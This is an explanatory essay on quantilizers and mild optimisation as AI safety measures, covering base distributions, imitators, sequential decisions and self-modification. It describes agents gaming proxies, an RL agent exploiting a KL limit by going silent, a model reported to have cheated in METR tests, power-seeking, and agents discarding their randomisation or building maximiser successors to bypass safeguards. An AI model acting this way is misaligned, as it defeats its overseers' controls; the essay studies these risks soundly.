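Neth derives a condition for when maximising a proxy eventually ends up worse than leaving things alone. Some valued feature that the proxy omits must be above its minimum today, and every achievable world in which that feature is at its minimum must be worse than the present one. The condition is quite plausible for most proxies that people use in public life, though the result doesn't show how soon maximising goes wrong.

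Competition for shared resources is probably the best reason to assume an adversary where no hostile person exists. A proxy's errors may be unrelated to its scores at first. But when everything draws on the same resources, actions get the highest scores by sacrificing whatever the proxy ignores, so the unmeasured losses are concentrated among the highest-scoring actions. A quantilizer samples from actions that people ordinarily take, and few of these sacrifice so much.

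Neth's own remedy is "chill optimization", which means pursuing a proxy until things start to get worse, then stopping and building a better one. Someone has to notice when V is falling, though no one has to measure it exactly. This may be hard because harm can take a long time to show, as with the stock trader, who could make money for years before the crash.

### Is planning for the worst too pessimistic?

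Economists have debated a similar question since at least the 1980s. Under maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced in 1989, a person who doesn't know the right probabilities considers a set of them and judges each option by its lowest expected utility over that set. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (Jin, Laeven and den Hertog, 2025) describes such an approach as protection against "malevolent nature". It also describes a softer version by Hansen and Sargent, which allows any probabilities but gives less weight to those far from a reference model, as measured by KL divergence. Taylor's game applies the same worst-case rule as maxmin expected utility, but the agent is unsure about the utility function instead of the probabilities.

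A field called preference-robust optimisation applies this rule to a person's own preferences. In *Preference Robust Optimization with Quasi-Concave Choice Functions in Multi-Attribute Decision-Making*, Wu, Haskell and colleagues (2020) first ask the person to choose between pairs of options. They keep every preference function that fits the answers and doesn't change too abruptly between similar options, then pick the decision whose worst case across those functions is best. Each answer leaves the adversary fewer functions to choose from. If the stock trader's employers say that research is no worse than the index fund, for instance, the adversary can no longer make research look terrible without making the index fund look at least as bad. Designers could use such answers alongside an overall budget k or in place of one.

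The usual complaint about judging options by their worst case is that this gives all the weight to one possibility, however far-fetched. Armstrong (2021), in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, describes an agent that wants to keep many variables above zero and judges its options by the worst-case utility function. If one variable is already negative, the agent will give up almost everything else it values, with no limit on how much it might lose, for a tiny chance of raising that variable above zero.

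Armstrong also argues, more generally, that anyone who prefers the minimum must have a reason, such as a risk that the average fails to capture. They could work out how bad that risk is and how much they would give up to avoid it, and include the answer in the expected utility. The agent could then weigh the risk against other things, which using the minimum doesn't allow.

One reader replied with the example of a vehicle that has to cross a minefield, where an opponent has placed a limited number of mines along the routes they expect it to take. If the driver can't predict the opponent, the best plan is to choose a route at random, with probabilities that do well against the worst placement of mines. Armstrong's argument seems weaker here because the driver has no reliable probabilities to average over. Designers who face a powerful search are in a partly similar position. The agent searches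 a vast number of actions for high scores, and errors are one source of high scores, although nobody placed those errors with the agent's choice in mind.

An agent can also compromise between the minimum and the average. Diffractor's work on infrafunctions covers the geometric average, and a reader suggested guarding only against the worst tenth of the possibilities. To compare these rules, suppose the agent considers 100 equally likely utility functions. A bold action is worth 10 under 99 of them and 0.1 under the last, while a cautious action is worth 1 under all of them.

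| Rule | Bold action | Cautious action |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.90 | 1 |
| Geometric average | 9.55 | 1 |
| Average of the worst tenth | 9.01 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 1 |

Only the minimum rejects the bold action, and here that seems excessive. If the last function gives the bold action a value of −99,000, as for the crash, the average falls to about −980 and the worst tenth to about −9,900, so both rules reject it too. The geometric average doesn't work with negative numbers, so the designers would have to choose a new zero point. If they set it at the worst outcome, the bold action scores zero, so one function is enough to reject it. However, the geometric average doesn't need the functions to be on comparable scales, because multiplying one of them by a constant changes every option's score by the same factor.

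Guarding against the worst tenth also amounts to facing an adversary who can make any utility function up to ten times more likely than the agent believes. This adversary does the most damage by drawing from the worst tenth of the functions, so it acts as a 0.1-quantilizer that aims for low utility instead of high. Guarding against the worst tenth is less extreme than guarding against the single worst function, but it requires a probability for each function. If those probabilities are badly wrong, it can fail in the same way as the plain average.

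### How likely the bad case has to be

Quantilizing can be worthwhile even when an adversarial error is unlikely. In the example with 1,000 equally likely actions, one action has a hidden harm of 1,000, and the designers don't know which. If p is the probability that the harmful action is the one a maximiser would choose, the maximiser's expected true utility is 1,000 × (1 − p). A quantilizer that draws from the best 45 actions has an expected true utility of at least 955.8, whichever action is harmful. So the quantilizer is certain to do better on average once p is above about 4.4%.

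If the hidden cost has nothing to do with the scores, p is only 0.1%, and maximising has a value of 999, compared with 977 for quantilizing. Maximising is also better when guarding against the worst tenth of the possible locations, with a value of 990. Quantilizing when it is unnecessary therefore loses about 22 points in 1,000.

Designers shouldn't assume that p is small, however. GPT-5.6 Sol owed much of its apparent performance in METR's tests to cheating.

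### Conditions for each policy

Maximising is appropriate when no single action can do much hidden harm, so that max U − L is above the best quantilizer's guarantee. A program that searches for mathematical proofs and submits them to a reliable proof checker comes close to meeting this condition. A false proof will almost never pass, and a failed attempt uses little more than computing time, provided the theorem is stated correctly. Maximising expected V is also appropriate when the designers have well-tested beliefs about V. Those beliefs have to cover everything that matters and be accurate for the rare, high-scoring actions that the agent will look for.

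Quantilizing suits a proxy with rare, disastrous errors that the designers can't locate. The designers need a limit on the average size of the error under γ, or good reason to think that hidden gains are small. Some common actions must also score well above average, as research does for the stock trader. The case for quantilizing is stronger if the errors probably have heavy tails, or if high scores tend to come from sacrificing things the proxy ignores.

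Imitation is appropriate when ordinary actions can do great unseen good as well as great unseen harm, and the designers know only how such actions turn out overall. An adviser on national policy may be in this position, since any piece of advice can have large effects decades later. Imitation is also the right choice when the proxy barely distinguishes between ordinary actions. Its results still depend on the people the agent copies. If E_γ[U] − k is negative and doing nothing is safe, the agent should do nothing.

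## Where the base distribution comes from and what it can hide

A quantilizer's guarantee is only as good as its base distribution γ, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from. The obvious candidate is the distribution of actions a competent person would take, but nobody can sample from it directly, so designers need a substitute.

Any error in the stand-in multiplies the quantilizer's own limit. Write γ for the distribution the designers trust and γ̂ for the one the agent really draws from. The quantilizer keeps π/γ̂ at or below 1/q, so

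π(a)/γ(a) ≤ (1/q) × γ̂(a)/γ(a).

In the stock trader example, people set off a crash 0.001% of the time. If the stand-in does so 0.1% of the time and does slightly less research, the expected true utility of a 0.3-quantilizer falls from about 6.7 to about −320. If the stand-in sometimes takes an action that no person would ever take, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Recorded human actions

The simplest stand-in for the base distribution is a record of what people did. The agent ranks the recorded actions by U and draws one from the top fraction q. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a closely related method in reinforcement learning, which estimates the value of each recorded action, discards those below a chosen quantile for their situation, and trains a policy to imitate the rest. A strict cut-off leaves a small sample of nearly optimal behaviour, such as ten actions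 from 10,000 records at q = 0.001, so the results depend heavily on chance. Loosening the cut-off keeps more data but pulls the policy back towards average behaviour.

Records make k easier to estimate because the recorded actions have already had at least their early consequences. Designers can check a random sample for harm that U leaves out. They may miss very rare harms, as with the trader's crash, and they will miss any that have not appeared yet.

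The records also come from past circumstances. An order that was harmless from one trader among thousands may do damage when it comes from an agent that controls a tenth of the market. There may be no records for a new situation.

### Learned imitators

Designers can use a model trained on the records to generate actions in new situations, and they can sample from it as often as they like. But the model can be too accurate. If it predicts a person's choice with near certainty, γ̂ puts almost all its probability on one action, and the quantilizer has almost nothing to select from.

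One reply is that people pass over many reasonable plans only because they didn't think of them. Designers could ask the model what the person would have done if the options had come in a different order, if the room had been slightly colder, or if a random word had come to mind. The distribution of answers would serve as γ̂. This seems fine for most decisions, but not when the change gives the person a reason to choose differently, as a colder room does when they are deciding whether to put on a jacket.

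A less accurate model is worse because it gives some probability to things the person would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even an ideal imitator does this. They study agents with a limit on KL divergence, not quantilizers, but the weakness is in the imitator, so it would also affect a quantilizer that uses one as its base distribution.

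Developers usually train an imitator to give high probability to what people did. If it puts 0.1% of its probability on things nobody would do, its average score (the logarithm of the probability it gave to the real action) drops by only about 0.001. Designers therefore learn very little from a good score on fresh human data about how large γ̂/γ is for the actions that matter.

The ideal imitator in Cohen and colleagues' main theorem considers every computer program that might describe the person, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Any program that fits the data has a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then pursues the proxy almost as well as possible. If describing the event, the proxy and the search for a plan takes Δ extra bits, the variant has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. The data can't separate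 the two, because they have made the same predictions so far. Once the event happens, roughly a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's behaviour is that of a near-maximiser, however careful the person was.

The same reasoning suggests a problem for quantilizers, because the near-maximiser's plans rank near the top by proxy score. If Δ is 20 bits, these plans make up about a millionth of γ̂. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 would then choose one of them about 0.1% of the time, and with q at one in a million it would do so nearly every time.

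More data helps extremely slowly, because simple but unprecedented events keep happening. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets and still meet new road conditions all the time.

No real system is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with a language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and earned more reward when a simulated student's replies were more positive. They capped the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation (nats are the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

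With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Starting the silence used much of the allowance, but continuing it used almost none, because by then Mixtral gave more silence a high probability. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose plain Mixtral's over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

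A quantilizer with q of about 1/22,000 also has a KL divergence of 10 nats from its base distribution. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the silence came from the imitator rather than the people it learned from.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an imitator that errs by underestimating the probabilities of a person's actions rather than overestimating them. It keeps every description of the person that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these descriptions gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

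If the true description is among the plausible ones, γ̂(a) is never above γ(a). A quantilizer could fill its top portion from γ̂ and ask for help if it ran out of probability before reaching q. Its choices would obey

π(a) ≤ γ̂(a)/q ≤ γ(a)/q,

which is the original guarantee, measured against the real person. Cohen and colleagues prove the matching result for KL limits. The requests for help also become rare over time.

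Nobody can compute this imitator, and how to approximate it is an open question. Training a group of models and comparing them may be a first step. But where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this approach without a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

### Prompting a generative model

Language models are imitators that already exist, and in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Jermyn examines how well they would serve as γ. The designers give the model a task, tell it that the writer is a good person who wants to accomplish the task, and let it write the plan. Sampling one plan is imitation, so to approximate a quantilizer the designers sample many plans and keep the best.

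A single draw is about as capable as a random good person, who is very unlikely to take over the world and equally unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. The designers can ask for an "extremely capable" person instead, but this changes the base distribution γ. The model might then play a brilliant biologist whose invention happens to make engineered pandemics easier.

Sampling many plans produces some that only a person unlikely to exist would write, or that the same biologist would write only on the best day of their life. It also makes it more likely that the model will simulate something that isn't human for at least one plan, such as a deceptive AI pretending to be a good biologist. Jermyn doesn't know how to avoid this.

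Quantilizing also takes a lot of computation for a small gain. With q = 0.001, the agent needs around 1,000 draws per decision to get only about 10 bits of selection. Jermyn suspects that developers would do better to use the computing power for a larger model, and concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying generative model.

A commenter replied that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than agents built some other way, not safer than the generative model, in cases where the training data are safe and light filtering is enough. The commenter worried more about unsafe training data than about the filtering, and suggested training a second model on the filtered plans to save computation. That seems workable once, but repeating it multiplies the limits from each round, so three rounds of keeping the top tenth could make a plan up to 1,000 times as likely as it was under the original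 γ.

### Measuring k without causing the harm

A generative model's plans are only text, so people can read them before anyone acts on them. For other kinds of γ, the obvious way to measure k is to try the actions, but trying a dangerous action does the damage that the designers want to prevent.

To be 95% sure that crashes make up no more than 1 in 100,000 of the trader's draws, the designers need about 300,000 trials without a crash. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, that many trials will cause three crashes on average.

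Simulations and expert reviews avoid the damage, but they only estimate the hidden cost. That estimate is another proxy, and it is most likely to be wrong about a rare plan with a subtle flaw. For irreversible harms, designers probably have to reason from what they know about people, such as how many traders have both the means and the desire to start a crash.

### A uniform distribution over plans

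Designers could avoid modelling people by treating every possible plan as equally likely, which makes sampling easy because a computer can generate random plans. But an estimate of k will look misleadingly good, because nearly all random plans achieve nothing. A quantilizer selects the few that achieve something difficult, and these needn't resemble anything a person would do. The earlier worry about filling the list with thousands of variations on one dangerous plan also holds here, since each variation adds to that plan's share of γ.

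Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a more general result about this kind of γ. They say an agent seeks power when it moves to positions from which it can reach many others. In their simplest example, Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, and a maximiser stays alive in four of them because two of the three outcomes require it.

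If one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, then at least n times as many shuffled versions of any utility function lead an agent to favour the larger set as lead it to favour the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for maximisers, satisficers, softmax agents, quantilizers with a uniform γ, and even agents that minimise utility.

Pac-Man shows why quantilizing doesn't help. Each entry below is the probability of staying alive.

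| q | Death scores highest | Death scores second | Death scores lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (maximiser) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 (imitation) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The average is the same for every q. Selecting less strongly can't remove the tendency, because a uniform γ already contains it.

The proof needs a base distribution γ that stays the same when outcomes are swapped, and human behaviour doesn't have this symmetry. Suppose people went left 98% of the time and took each of the two fruits 1% of the time. A 0.5-quantilizer would then go left at least 96% of the time, whatever its utility function. If people in the agent's position would seize control of a power grid once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000. But people do seek power in everyday ways, such as saving money or gaining allies, and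 a q-quantilizer can make this behaviour up to 1/q times as common.

### When only rare plans succeed

Human behaviour is a useful γ only if people succeed at the task reasonably often. Let s be the probability under γ of succeeding safely, and h the probability of succeeding by harmful means. An agent that samples from γ restricted to successful plans does harm with probability h/(s + h). If s is smaller than h, the agent is more likely than not to do harm, even when h is extremely small.

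Kwa works through such a case in *The murderous shortcut* (2024). An agent has to build a tower by placing a brick at every step. At each step, the base distribution γ assigns probability 1/4 to placing a normal brick, 1/4 to placing a wobbly brick, and almost all the rest to doing nothing. It assigns probability 10⁻²⁰ to placing a normal brick and pressing a button that kills the person in the room. While that person is alive, they will knock over any tower with a wobbly brick in it.

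To succeed safely, the agent therefore needs a normal brick at every step, and the chance of that is 1/4 per step. After a murder, either kind of brick counts, so the chance rises to 1/2. The odds that a successful agent has killed someone roughly double with each extra brick. Murder becomes more likely than not at 65 bricks, and its probability is above 99% by 75 bricks.

The quantilizer's theorem still holds here, but its guarantee is useless. A tower of 75 bricks succeeds about once in 10⁴² draws from γ, so 1/q is about 10⁴² and the upper bound on the probability of murder is far above 1.

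The example relies on a γ that is very bad at building towers. If γ instead placed a normal brick 99% of the time, it would finish a 75-brick tower safely in 47% of attempts. The agent could then use a q of nearly one half, and the chance of murder would be below one in 10¹⁷. So a quantilizer suits tasks that people already sometimes do well, but is a poor choice for tasks far beyond them.

Armstrong makes a similar point with diagrams that plot each action's proxy score against its hidden cost. In the favourable diagram, most actions have mediocre scores and low costs. A smaller group has good scores and low costs, and a thin tail has the best scores and enormous costs. With a well-chosen q, the top fraction consists mostly of the smaller group. If q is too large, mediocre actions outnumber the good ones. If q is too small, the whole top fraction lies in the tail, as it does for the stock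 trader once q falls to 0.001%.

In the unfavourable diagram, every high score comes with a high cost, so no choice of q gives a good result. Armstrong mainly blames the proxy, which seems fair, but the designers may not know which diagram describes their situation.

Armstrong suggests setting up the task so that a safe, high-scoring plan certainly exists. For example, designers could ask for one paperclip, cap the utility at one paperclip, and leave some steel and simple tools within reach. People can see how to make a paperclip with these, and if there is one safe plan, there are probably many similar ones. The cap also stops extreme plans from outscoring ordinary ones. If the stock trader's utility were capped at 10, research would score the same as causing a crash. An agent that sampled from γ restricted to the top-scoring actions would then cause a crash only once in 30,000 decisions,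 the same rate as the 0.3-quantilizer.

### Is a quantilizer just a maximiser with a short output?

Another objection is that a q-quantilizer is in practice a perfect maximiser that can output only about log₂(1/q) bits. People at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its outputs and were mostly dissatisfied with the idea, so on this view quantilizers fail too.

A strategy that someone can write down in n bits makes up roughly 2^−n of all random programs, so a quantilizer with q of about 2^−n does at least as well as the best such strategy. Conversely, if a pseudo-random generator produces a fixed list of a few times 2^n strategies, the list will almost certainly include one from the top 2^−n, and a maximiser can specify that entry with n bits plus a constant.

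Both directions compare only proxy scores, but the quantilizer's guarantee is about hidden cost. The first also assumes that γ is a distribution over random programs. If γ is human behaviour, there may be a 20-bit program that the maximiser can run but the quantilizer can't, because no person would ever run it. The constant also matters, because 20 extra bits multiply 1/q, and therefore the limit on expected cost, by about a million.

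With q = 0.001, a quantilizer has only about as much influence over the outcome as someone choosing one plan from 1,000. This is fairly safe and may be quite useful if trustworthy people wrote the plans, but such weak selection is no reason to trust the chosen plan if a random generator wrote them.

### Distant effects of ordinary actions

Even if γ consists of the actions of decent, competent people, some of those actions may do great hidden harm. Small actions can have huge effects through long chains of events. For example, a trader who delays a stranger in a doorway may change whom the stranger meets and marries. People can't foresee these effects, but Taylor worried that a superintelligent agent might. A quantilizer could then keep the hidden harms in γ and lose the hidden benefits that had offset them.

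Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, each with a distant effect of size 10,000 that is good for half the actions and bad for the other half. Under imitation, these effects average to zero. But if the 100 actions with the best proxy scores all have bad effects, a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected hidden loss of 10,000. The average size of the error is also 10,000, so the guarantee only limits the expected loss to 100,000, which is useless because no action's hidden loss can exceed 10,000.

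That is the worst case. If the proxy is unrelated to the distant effects, the top 100 should contain about as many good effects as bad ones, and the expected effect is still zero. The danger is greatest when U counts results far in the future, such as profit over the next century, and the agent can foresee them. Designers can reduce the risk by having U count only near-term results, but this doesn't restore the guarantee, because near-term success and distant harm may share a cause.

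### Limiting harm in one domain

Taylor also proposed "targeted impact". As MIRI describes it, the designers specify a restricted domain in which the quantilizer has low impact, but don't require low impact overall. This is meant to gain more of the benefits of maximising without a proportional rise in harm. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) takes the opposite approach, aiming for an AI that has little effect on the world in general, with specific exceptions for the good it is supposed to do.

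Jermyn asked readers to explain what targeted impact changes, since the algorithm seemed to be the same as before. Plausibly, only the definition of cost changes. The theorem holds for every non-negative cost, including one that counts only the harm in a single domain.

Suppose an agent designs vaccines, and its designers want it to have a large effect on disease without damaging the computer network it runs on. If people's ordinary vaccine designs do k units of damage to the network on average, a q-quantilizer does at most k/q on average. This k is probably tiny, so the designers can use a much smaller q than if they had to count every possible harm. Distant effects count only if they reach the network. But the guarantee doesn't cover a vaccine's dangerous side effects, because those don't damage the network, so the designers would still need clinical trials.

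## Sequences of decisions and agents that build other agents

The quantilizer's limit on expected cost covers a single choice. An agent that acts many times could quantilize each action in turn or quantilize its whole plan at once. In 2015, Taylor used two simple games to show that these methods behave differently.

### Quantilizing each step or the whole plan

In each of two games, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. Under the base distribution γ, every number is equally likely and the two picks are independent. An agent that quantilizes each game separately with q = 12.5% picks two numbers between 0.875 and 1. An agent that quantilizes the pair with q = 12.5% draws from the eighth of all pairs with the highest total scores, which are those that add up to at least 1.5. It can pick 0.6 and 0.95, which the first agent cannot, because 0.6 is below 0.875.

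Suppose harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. Under γ this happens in 1 of 64 draws on average. The agent that chooses separately causes harm every time, so its expected harm is 64 times that of γ. The agent that chooses jointly causes harm one time in eight, so its expected harm is 8 times that of γ, the most its q allows.

| Agent | Average total score | Worst-case cost, relative to γ |
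|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1.000 | 1 |
| Joint choice, q = 1/8 | 1.667 | 8 |
| Separate choices, q = 1/8 each | 1.875 | 64 |
| Joint choice, q = 1/64 | 1.882 | 64 |

The separate choices score higher than the joint choice with the same q only because they are riskier. At equal risk, the joint choice scores slightly higher, as Taylor's optimality theorem implies.

If an agent quantilizes separately at each of T steps, the limit on its cost relative to γ grows to (1/q)^T. For the stock trader quantilizing every day with q = 0.3, the worst-case cost over a year of 250 trading days is about 10¹³¹ times that of γ, so the guarantee is useless.

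Quantilizing the whole plan keeps the limit at 1/q, but over a long sequence it achieves little. In 100 of the number games, an imitator scores about 50 in total, and an agent that quantilizes each game with q = 0.1 scores 95. An agent that quantilizes the whole sequence with q = 0.1 scores only about 55, because γ nearly always produces a total close to 50 and even the best tenth of its sequences aren't much better. Quantilizing each game separately under the same overall limit would require q ≈ 0.977 per game, which drops just the worst 2.3% of the numbers and gives a total of about 51.

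Separate choices are much safer if the total harm is the sum of the harm done at each step, and the harm at each step depends only on the action taken then. The expected harm, both at each step and in total, is then at most 1/q times what it is under γ. For the trader with q = 0.3, the chance of a crash during the year rises from about 0.25% to 0.83%, a factor of 3.3 that stays the same however many days the trader works.

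### Trades that spell out a program

Taylor's second example shows the risk of assuming that the total cost of a series of actions is the sum of their individual costs. Every minute, an AI system either buys or sells one share of Google. Under γ, it does each half the time. Another computer records these trades in a file, writing 0 for each purchase and 1 for each sale. After a million minutes, or nearly two years, that computer runs the file as a program.

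If the trades match the source code of a dangerous AI, the computer launches it. No single trade is unusual, because γ makes each one with probability one half. Designers who assume that harms add up would conclude that this sequence is at most twice as harmful as trading at random. But if the code fills the whole file, γ would produce it with a probability of only 2^(−1,000,000). An agent that quantilized the whole sequence with q = 0.5 could at most double that probability.

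Taylor notes that quantilizing each trade independently wouldn't lead to this outcome. An agent that ranks each trade by the profit from that trade has no reason to write the program. This depends heavily on how the agent ranks trades. With two equally likely actions and q = 0.5, a quantilizer always takes the better one. If such a quantilizer ranked each trade by total profit over the coming decades, and expected to rank later trades in the same way, it would in effect maximise over whole sequences. It would then write the program if it expected that to make the most profit.

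Taylor thought independent quantilizing is usually safe in practice, and asked whether some assumption about costs would allow it while still ruling out the hidden program. The assumption would have to be weaker than additive costs but stronger than no assumption at all.

### Quantilal control

In April 2018 Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, extended quantilizing to agents that act over time. She used a finite Markov decision process, a standard model in which the world is always in one of a finite number of states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state has a proxy reward, and the agent's utility is the average of these rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

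Kosoy assumes that the hidden cost has the same form as the utility. The adversary attaches a penalty of zero or more to each state, and the agent incurs the penalty whenever it is in that state, however it got there. The average penalty under a trusted base policy must be at most k. Write π(s) for the share of time the agent spends in state s, with the same discount for later times, and γ(s) for the share under the base policy. The guaranteed value is then

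E_π[U] − k × max π(s)/γ(s).

This is the formula from Taylor's game with states in place of actions. Kosoy calls a policy quantilal if it maximises this value.

A quantilal policy isn't usually a draw from the top fraction of γ, because the agent can't choose freely how much time to spend in each state. For instance, a trader can't sell shares every day without buying some. If the agent could produce any pattern of visits to states, the best one would be the ordinary quantilizer's.

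Kosoy proved that quantilal policies share several convenient properties with ordinary optimal ones:

- There is always a quantilal policy that is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and the time. The agent doesn't need to remember how it reached that state.
- If each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, there is a stationary quantilal policy, which ignores the time as well.
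- A computer can find the guaranteed value in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, a quantilal policy may have to randomise. It also depends on where the agent starts, because the starting point affects which states the base policy visits and therefore where the adversary can put large penalties.

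Kosoy's first algorithm found a quantilal policy only to within a chosen margin of error. A follow-up, *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, removes the margin with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The unknowns are the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state, and the guaranteed value G. The program makes G as large as possible under three kinds of constraint:

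1. The shares add up to 1 and fit the way the world moves from state to state.
2. The agent never visits a state that the base policy never visits.
3. For every state s that the base policy does visit, G ≤ E_π[U] − k × π(s)/γ(s).

In each state, the agent then picks actions in proportion to their shares. The third constraint covers all of the adversary's strategies because the worst one puts the whole penalty on a single state.

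So quantilizing over time is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning, provided that harm attaches to individual states. In the hidden program example, if the states record only share prices and the agent's holdings, no state describes the dangerous pattern, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. If each state also includes the contents of the file, the guarantee covers the program, but there are then more than 2 to the power of 1,000,000 states, which is too many for an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states.

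Kosoy's results also assume that the agent already knows how the world works. Kosoy planned to extend them to agents that have to learn this, and hoped that a base policy that rarely falls into irreversible traps could help such an agent avoid them too.

### Drawing a plan one step at a time

Designers who don't want to assume that harm attaches to states can quantilize whole policies, but the search soon becomes impractical. As SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* points out, the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states. (SatisfIA is a research project on agents that pursue goals without maximising anything.)

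Gillen suggests building the plan one step at a time while keeping the whole-plan distribution. The agent draws the first step using the whole-plan quantilizer's probabilities for first steps, then draws the second using its probabilities for second steps given the first, and so on. In the two number games with q = 12.5%, if the first number is 0.95, the agent draws the second evenly from between 0.55 and 1. If the first number is 0.6, it draws the second evenly from between 0.9 and 1. This gives exactly the same distribution as choosing both numbers together, so the worst case is 8 times the cost of γ instead of 64 times.

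The steps need not be in chronological order. A planner could start from the goal, work out which intermediate states would lead to it, and quantilize towards those.

Drawing the first step correctly is the hard part, because the agent has to know how much of γ's probability lies in good continuations of each possible first step. In the number games, for example, the agent should say a number close to 1 much more often than one just above 0.5, because more second numbers then give a good result. One reader doubted that real plans often divide up exactly this way, and pointed out that a plan made of individually likely actions may still be very unlikely as a whole.

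Gillen replied that approximate divisions might change q only slightly, but did not prove this. If the approximation is too rough, the agent could correct it by rejection sampling, which means generating candidate plans with the approximate method and discarding some at random so that the rest have the right probabilities. The agent can do this because the correct probability of any plan it has generated, γ(a)/q, is easy to calculate. The correction can take a lot of computing time if the approximate method rarely produces the right kind of plan.

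### Why an agent might remove its own randomness

An agent that can rewrite its own code or write new programs could undo all of this with a single action. If it has an ordinary utility function, it has a reason to do so, because randomising never increases its expected utility. If the stock trader could compare designs by expected profit alone, it would find that a 0.3-quantilizer makes about 10 and a maximiser 1,000, so it would prefer the maximiser.

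Alignment researchers say that a design tiles if agents with that design build successors with the same design. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that quantilizers tile, because a quantilizer "has no special reason to preserve the quantilization algorithm" when it improves itself or builds new agents. *Mild optimization*, a reference page on the subject, is more hopeful. It calls a design reflectively consistent if an agent with that design approves of building another agent like itself, and reflectively stable if the agent doesn't equally approve of building something else. A satisficer is consistent but not stable, because a maximiser would also meet the satisficer's target. The page says quantilizers make some progress towards stability, because they are less willing to turn themselves into maximisers or build stronger optimisers.

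These two views are compatible. A quantilizer builds a maximiser at most 1/q times as often as γ does, but nothing in the method favours quantilizers as successors. Suppose people in the agent's position would build a quantilizer and a maximiser equally often. The maximiser will probably rank higher on U, so the agent is at least as likely to build it as the quantilizer.

Repeated decisions make this risk worse, because a single maximiser could be enough to do the harm. If people would build a maximiser in one decision out of 10,000, a 0.1-quantilizer might do so in one out of 1,000. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance that it builds at least one is then about 63%, compared with about 10% for an agent that imitates people.

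*Mild optimization* describes the building of other agents as the key problem for the whole approach. A sufficiently clever person who wants to avoid effort may eventually build an AI to do the work, and an AI told not to try too hard may do the same. Under the page's criteria, the agent may build a second agent that optimises just as mildly, but not a hard optimiser, even if building one takes little effort. The extra optimisation could also arise without a complete new agent, because at many points in its reasoning an agent could take the highest-ranked option as easily as a random high-ranked one.

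### Agents with a reason to keep randomising

Diffractor replies that the argument against randomness applies only to agents with an ordinary utility function. An agent that plans for the worst case, as one with an infrafunction does, can gain by randomising. Removing the randomness would lower its score by its own standard, however intelligent it became.

Diffractor proves a dynamic consistency theorem showing that this preference lasts. Suppose an agent starts with an infrafunction F and observes a history h. F can be updated after h so that, judged by the original F, maximising the updated version does at least as well as switching to any other goal. The agent therefore never has a reason to replace its infrafunction with a plain utility function.

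The update replaces each utility function V in the set with

P(h) × V + (the part of E[V] that comes from cases where h does not happen).

Here P(h) is the probability of observing h, and the second term is a constant that depends on what the agent would have done if it had not observed h. With this constant, the updated score of any behaviour after h equals the original score of the agent's complete policy. Maximising one therefore maximises the other, which proves the theorem.

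A small example shows why an agent has to care about events that didn't happen. The agent knows that its designers want either V₁ or V₂, and it scores each policy by the lower of its values under the two. It tosses a fair coin. After heads, it has no choice, and the outcome is worth 10 under V₁ and 0 under V₂. After tails, it can choose A, which has the same values as the heads outcome, or B, which is worth 0 under V₁ and 10 under V₂.

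| Plan for tails | E[V₁] | E[V₂] | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose A or B at random | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Choose B | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Before the toss, the best plan is to choose B after tails, because heads already provides for V₁. An agent that forgot about heads once the coin had landed would find the two options equally good and choose at random, so before the toss it would want to rewrite its future self. Diffractor's update adds a constant of 5 to V₁ after tails, to account for what heads would have provided, so the agent still chooses B.

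This rule is demanding because the agent has to know what it would have done after every history that didn't occur, as well as how the environment behaves. The theorem's guarantee also applies only to a quantilizer that chooses a policy for the whole sequence. An agent that starts each step with a fresh budget k is solving a different problem, as Taylor's two games show.

### Gillen's objection

Gillen likes infrafunctions for describing the goals of soft optimisers, but thinks the theorem misses the main difficulty. The theorem shows that an agent has no incentive to change its own goal, whereas Gillen uses "reflective stability" to mean that an agent with a safeguard such as randomisation almost never follows a plan that indirectly gets round the safeguard. Hard tasks usually require new optimisation procedures, which won't have the safeguard unless someone adds it.

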